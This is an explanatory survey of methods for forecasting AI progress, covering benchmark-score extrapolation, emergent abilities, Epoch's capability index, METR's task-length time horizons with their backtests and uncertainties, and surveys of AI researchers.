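Hendrycks and colleagues offered the figure as what would follow if the trend continued, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. The trend broke within 15 months, though the changes that broke it were more modest than the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" they had in mind. In their own experiments, training the smallest GPT-2 on extra exercises had raised its score about as much as multiplying the parameters by 130, so there was already evidence that adding data was more efficient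 than adding parameters. Human forecasters could allow for such changes, but they also expected far too little progress on MATH.

### Fitting an S-curve

A few months before the MATH paper, Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, had tried a more careful extrapolation. OpenAI had published the scores of eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3, on dozens of language benchmarks. Finnveden's procedure had five steps:

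1. **Rescale the scores.** To correct for guessing, he converted each accuracy $a$ into $s=(a-g)/(m-g)$, where $g$ is the score from guessing and $m$ is the highest achievable score. Where a human score existed, he set $m$ about 5% above it.
2. **Average by category.** He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and gave each the same weight. Otherwise arithmetic, with ten benchmarks and a sudden rise at the end, would have dominated the average.
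3. **Plot against training loss.** OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently much for the small ones and made them look good for their size. A plot against size would therefore understate what scaling achieves.
4. **Fit the curve.** An S-curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the task is to find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha-\beta\ln L$, where $L$ is the loss.
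5. **Convert loss into compute.** The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues gave the compute needed for each level of loss.

Small errors in the scores cause large errors in the estimated compute. Suppose a rescaled score rises from 30% to 40% when compute grows tenfold. On an S-curve through those two points, reaching 90% takes 5.9 more tenfold increases. If the later score were 42%, it would take 4.8, so a difference of two points changes the estimated compute by a factor of 12. Finnveden knew that noisy data rarely show where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend, and he drew straight lines alongside the S-curves for comparison. He preferred the S-curves but thought they were more likely to underestimate the pace of progress than to overestimate it.

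He forecast that near-maximum scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, and that they would more likely than not arrive by the time compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million. Together, better methods and possible bottlenecks might lower the compute needed by a factor of ten.

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared Google's PaLM model with curves previously fitted to the GPT-3 family. PaLM's average score was on the trend. Its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were above the trend, while its scores on sentence completion, factual questions and pronoun puzzles were below. This average was slightly disappointing because methods had improved in the two years since GPT-3.

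In 2023 he redrew the curves with the Chinchilla scaling law, which implied faster progress for the same compute, and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's average was again on trend, although this result relied on an outside estimate of its compute and covered only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. One of the four scores was above its curve, one was on it and two were below. PaLM 2 was also close to the average trend, but its position depended on leaked figures for its size and training data.

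These checks are encouraging but cover only a limited increase in compute. GPT-4 used roughly 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, far less than the 1,000-fold increase at which Finnveden thought models might begin to reach near-maximum scores. He also had an easier problem than Hendrycks and colleagues, because scores in most of his categories were already rising steadily, whereas every GPT-2 score on MATH remained very low.

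### Abilities that appear suddenly

Arithmetic and unscrambling words did not fit Finnveden's general pattern. Scores on them stayed flat across the smaller models, then rose very quickly among the largest. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, whose scores may all be no better than guessing.

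Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out their argument. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the share of right answers rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. That share seems to leap from almost nothing, but a forecaster who tracks the token probabilities sees a steady rise and can calculate the share from them. OpenAI used a similar idea when it forecast GPT-4's programming score from the logarithm of the pass rate.

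However, finer scoring does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark. Accuracy improved sharply only after training loss had fallen below a certain level, and so did two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Models above that level of loss therefore give forecasters little to extrapolate from, whichever of these measures they use.

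Chance can also make scores harder to predict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition in training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. Their scores on longer sums fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. For a task like this, a smooth curve through the average scores would describe few of the actual models, and a forecaster can at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will succeed.

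### Averages and single tasks

Jumps in score affect forecasts of an average less, because different tasks jump at different scales. Owen (2024) backtested this on BIG-bench by fitting curves to models trained with less compute and predicting the scores of models trained with about ten times more. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the benchmark's more difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. A forecast with an 18-point error cannot distinguish a model that fails two-thirds of the time from one that fails half the time. This is a problem for anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability, because they need a forecast for a single task.

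In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on the relation between training loss and task scores. Scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, though some of the rest may be predictable with another curve. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. A straight-line trend on one set of test questions is therefore weak grounds for expecting the same trend on another.

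### Release dates instead of compute

Outside forecasters can mostly no longer predict scores from compute, because companies have stopped publishing how much they use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 27 closed systems, meaning those whose developers do not release the models, and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of them, including all those released in 2026.

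Forecasters who don't use compute to predict scores usually use dates instead. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), a forecast that repeated the latest score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a 45% smaller average error than one that used the mean of all past scores. In month-by-month tests, every method that modelled the trend over time did better than repeating the latest score.

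Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. They could start from compute or from release date, and go to the score directly or through a measure of general ability. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without seeing their names. The other was a common factor, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted each method to older models and predicted newer ones. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

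| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues chose the route through Elo for their real forecasts, since nearly all leading models had a rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the common factor. They fitted a straight line from date to rating and an S-curve from rating to score:

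$$\text{Elo}=c\cdot\text{date}+d\qquad\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\cdot\text{Elo}+f)}}$$

The forecasts covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a great deal.

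At the turn of the year the best published score was about 81%, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. Measured in log-odds, progress from 62% was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

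Faulty problems that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of the miss, because the S-curve was based on the assumption that a perfect model would score 100%.

The 54% forecast is harder to score because it was for models in a simple scaffold that did no extra computation while answering, and by 2026 leading models reasoned at length by default. It was probably much too low as a forecast of what a user would get without special engineering.

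The stated uncertainty varied widely between benchmarks. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the median date was March 2026 and the 95% range ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For human-expert level on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of nearly eight years reflects how few models there were to fit, but it is of little use for planning. The backtests could not show whether the ranges were the right width, because some test periods lasted only two months.

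### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark usually saturates within a year or two, which leaves a short stretch of data for any trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one long series. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, then searched for the values that best reproduced the scores:

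$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one group of models has scores on benchmarks A and B, and a later group has scores on B and C, Ho and colleagues can use B to estimate how hard C is compared with A. To get enough of these links, they kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set both using WinoGrande, an older benchmark of pronoun puzzles.

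*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* provides some independent support for using log-odds here. It compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two tests was roughly constant in log-odds but not in percentage points, though six models is a very small sample.

A single number for capability leaves out specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all models still score near zero on them. A forecaster who relied on those difficulty estimates would repeat part of the MATH error by taking a long period of flat scores as a sign that later gains will be slow.

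The formula does not include time, but the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend for three years from October 2025 would add about three times that difference.

To test this kind of forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and every later model that set a new record in the test was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it was close to the worst case for their method, so an error described as slight is a fairly good result. But their forecast, like one based on a scaling law, could not account for a new training method.

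When Ho and colleagues let the trend line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, or 1.95 times as fast. At those rates, a forecaster who kept to the old slope would be about half a year behind after one year. The evidence for a sharp break is weaker than the ratio suggests. When the researchers ran their detection method on simulated data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average. The measured speed-up also fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold.

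Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and as Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out, earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits it. Epoch has looked for the speed-up in several ways:

- Dividing the record by date, Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It urges caution with estimates from before 2023, which are very uncertain.
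- Dividing it by type of model, Epoch AI found gains of 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models, against 6 for models without reasoning.
- Across four different measures of progress, Epoch AI found a speed-up in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Three measures agree, which makes a false alarm less likely, but they all track the same models and so are not independent. Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no speedup. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, but the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could also have gone unnoticed. The estimated speedup in the index comes five months before the first reasoning models, so either something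 else had already begun to raise the pace or the data are too noisy to date the change to the month.

A forecaster who missed the acceleration and extended the old rate of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have expected a gain of 16 points by April 2026. The new rate gives 30 points, so the forecast would have been almost a year behind by then.

### When the scores run out

Joining benchmarks together works only as long as someone keeps making harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a retrospective study, tested whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it would do on hard ones. The researchers called a problem saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all solved it. They then used a newer model's correct solutions to those problems to estimate its ability on the remaining, harder problems, whose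 results they withheld from the method.

They tried several ways of extracting the information, on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Counting features such as solution length gave no statistically significant improvement. Having a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which came from the more capable model cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3 relative to using the saturated scores alone.

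The factor makes the method look better than it is, because the method was compared with a weak baseline. All models have perfect scores on saturated problems, so the baseline gave every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months. This is a "no change" forecast, so part of the improvement must come from recognising that newer models are stronger, which a trend line would also have predicted.

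The method was also unreliable when the researchers applied it to earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat even this baseline in four of ten tests. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, as Ho and colleagues' trend line had. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in programming, cybersecurity and science, and companies with closed models often withhold that reasoning from outsiders.

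## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Any trend in benchmark scores ends when models near the maximum score. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure with no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because models seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That trend gives a horizon of about 8 hours for November 2026, but by then the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

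### From timed experts to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and the longest take people up to 30 hours. METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and each task typically gets about four attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

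Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each model:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the model succeeds on 98% of one-minute tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours. Because this curve is shallow, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model solved 55% of the 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be almost 17 hours.

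Last, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not by itself make the growth look exponential.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals who were timed had no background on each task, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

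### The record since March 2025

METR's original report noted that time horizons might have started doubling faster in 2024, every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that only six data points supported this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had earlier thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of 8 hours by that month. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of just over two hours.

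In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, were:

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The full-period figures barely differ, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. From 2023 onwards, the new tasks made progress look faster because they lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the choice of tasks, although the original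 tasks also showed a shorter doubling time in recent years.

The horizons of some leading models show how quickly the measure has risen:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
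| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and others | by November 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first five rows are METR's January figures. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added Mythos Preview, the last model in the original series. It warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, so that model's result is best read as a lower limit.

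METR resumed in November with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the length of tasks AI can complete at a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

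If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and November 2026. At the seven-month rate it would have doubled three times, so the pace multiplier for the March 2025 trend is about 1.8. METR had also predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, or roughly 170 working hours. If the doubling time returned to seven months after November 2026, the 50% horizon would still reach that length in early 2028, two years before the deadline.

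### Four extrapolations to the end of 2026

At the end of 2025 the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. If a horizon of $h_0$ doubles every $T$ months, after $m$ months it is

$$h=h_0\times 2^{m/T}$$

The end of 2026 is 13 months after Opus 4.5's release, and METR's November report came after 12. Five hours grows as follows:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | November 2026 | End of 2026 |
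|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's March 2025 trend | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 35 hours | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 report | 50 hours | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months | Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 88 hours | 112 hours |

The measured horizon of about 40 hours in November falls between the second and third rows. The 3.6-month rate was not available as a forecast in January, so only the other three can be fairly compared. The long-run trend would have reached 40 hours nine months late, and the trend from 2024 about three months early. The 4.3-month trend was the most accurate of the three. It covers a period long enough to smooth out a few exceptional models but short enough to leave out the slower years before 2023, though a single result cannot show that a three-year window is generally the right one.

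The forecast also depends on the starting point. The 95% range for Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, those become 23 and 99 hours by the end of 2026, a wider gap than the one between the forecasts from the first two rates in the table. A line through many models is a safer starting point than a single measurement because it depends less on the latest model.

The LessWrong post on the faster trend predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so no return to the old pace was visible by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

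### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her median because the pace might have increased. Starting from a horizon of five hours, her median implied a doubling every 5.7 months. Her 80th percentile required a doubling every 4.3 months, the same rate that METR found with its new tasks for the period since 2023.

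Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had abandoned the forecast by 5 March. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally because its range was 5.3 to 66 hours. She found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set with an estimated length of over 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it, and she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by then.

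The November result of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range. Her median was too low, but by less than three months of progress at the reported 3.6-month doubling time. Her March guess appears to have been too high, since growth from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months at that pace and only six weeks of the year remained. She had doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon, so she may still have been right about what agents could do. Judged against METR's measurements, though, a smaller revision would have been more accurate.

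### The uncertainty in a single horizon

A model's horizon is easiest to estimate when the task set includes many tasks the model can do and many it can't. By early 2026, few tasks in the set were too hard for the best models. With the original set, the upper end of Opus 4.5's range was 4.4 times its central estimate. METR's extra tasks reduced this ratio to 2.3 in January, but it was 5.5 for Opus 4.6, released the next month. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

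In March 2026 METR published a research note that showed how far reasonable changes to the analysis could move the result for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | as low as 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
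| Correcting for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon would have been lower if the model had done better on easy tasks. METR's curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally failed them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

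The result for private tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15% of the set is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, the machine learning research benchmark. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several of these five, and they account for nearly all of the gap. Developers can train on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and Opus 4.6 was good at this kind of optimisation problem in general.

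Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. A model that solves one of these is credited with completing a longer task than it did.

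Every change in the table lowers the horizon, which suggests that 12 hours was somewhat too high. The effect on a forecast is limited, because even the largest reduction in the central estimate, 40%, equals about three months of progress at a 4.3-month doubling time. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

### Signs of levelling off

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look alike, so some researchers asked whether growth in the series was already slowing. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to data from 15 frontier models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. They placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. They presented this as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not as a rigorous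 forecast of their own.

An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. In December, METR had already published a horizon slightly above that range for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, at 289 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The results from later models clearly refute this version of the argument.

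The curve had fitted the earlier data well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a 20-minute error counted the same for a two-minute horizon as for a three-hour one, and the latest models had most of the influence. METR's line uses logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors alike, so it gives more weight to the steady growth of the early years. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

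Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves can look exponential for a long time, as each new technique takes over from the last, but flattens once the final curve has passed its inflection point. They estimated that the inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

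The November 2026 report counts against the second date, because growth was still rapid, but the evidence is weaker than for the simple curve. Only five months had passed since that date, and growth slows gradually after an inflection point. Mythos Preview's result in May was also only a lower limit, so the original series cannot show how much of the rise to a working week came after June. Curve fitting cannot settle the more general claim that exponential growth needs a supply of new techniques. METR rejects S-curve fits partly because early data cannot show where the curve will bend, a reason Finnveden also gave for benchmarks.

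### Unequal steps on the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a spline, a flexible curve whose slope can change, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose, so a 20-minute task was hardly harder for a model than a 4-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

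In repeated tests on groups of tasks set aside from the fitting, the new curve had better average scores than a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures, including Brier and logarithmic scores. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% ranges.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, and their result does not overturn it. They also estimate each model's ability on a scale that does not use human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons and closer to them than the horizons from the new curve, so METR's plot may track ability better than hours of human work. A forecaster who extends the line can have some confidence that models will keep improving at a similar rate, but less confidence that a given point on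 it corresponds to, for example, 200 hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship for tasks beyond 30 hours, where it could flatten or steepen again.

### How robust is the doubling time?

An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every time horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in human task times by carrying it through the whole calculation, allowing for people who failed a task, tasks with few attempts, and lengths that experts had guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

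Errors that grow with task length could still change the slope of the trend line, and the check did not test for one of them. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most capable people. If so, their times would understate how long an average expert needs for long tasks, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

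The choice of tasks remains the larger weakness, as the January revision showed when it shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 20%. Task choice also affects what the trend means, because METR's original tasks all have results that a program can check, and developers can use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found its own evidence of faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can also check results, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside two AI companies. Estimates for matching models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ratios include error from that conversion as well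 as any gap between tests and real work.

### Tasks longer than a working week

The further the trend is extended, the harder it also becomes to say what counts as a single task. METR counts only coherent work that can't easily be split up, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that few tasks are a year long in this sense. Finding a software bug can take an hour of continuous thought in which each step depends on the previous one, but a year-long project usually consists of parts that different people can do at the same time, coordinated through written plans.

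If all large projects could be divided cleanly into smaller tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. The horizon in human hours could then jump far above the trend line without a comparable improvement in the models. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large class of software, since agents can do far more record-keeping than people have the patience for.

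A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that would take one programmer five years might take a team a few months, so on that scale the horizons for the largest projects would be shorter and the trend less steep.

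## Surveys of AI researchers

Many questions about AI lack the past measurements needed to draw a trend line, so another way to forecast is to ask the people who do the research. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 forecasts matched the next six years fairly well, but respondents in 2022 expected much slower progress than occurred. In 2024, the median respondent expected a feat of mathematics to take about thirty years, and an AI system achieved it in less than two.

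### Four surveys with nearly the same questions

The main question in each survey concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns the full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than a human. Grace and colleagues combine the answers into a curve and report the year in which it reaches 50%:

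| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 results appeared in a journal in 2018. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the 2023 results. More than 1,000 researchers answered a fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts released it in September 2026.

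The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the last two surveys. The wording hardly changed, but Grace and colleagues also surveyed a wider population in 2023, adding four publication venues to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences they had drawn from in 2016 and 2022.

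AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tried to get a fair sample. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach from the six venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid many respondents $50. The team randomly chose which questions each person saw, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

A response rate of 15% still leaves room for bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts found one difference in response rates that would make the dates too late. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI sooner than others did, but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. AI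 Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### Different wording, different dates

Grace and colleagues ask most of their timing questions in two forms. Some respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Others give the chance that it will happen within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. In 2016, the median respondent to the first form gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent to the second gave it a 30% chance within the same period, although the two forms should produce matching answers.

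Narrower questions show the same effect, but less consistently. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of composing a US Top 40 song within 10 years when asked for a year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two forms of question on ten tasks. The probability form implied later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

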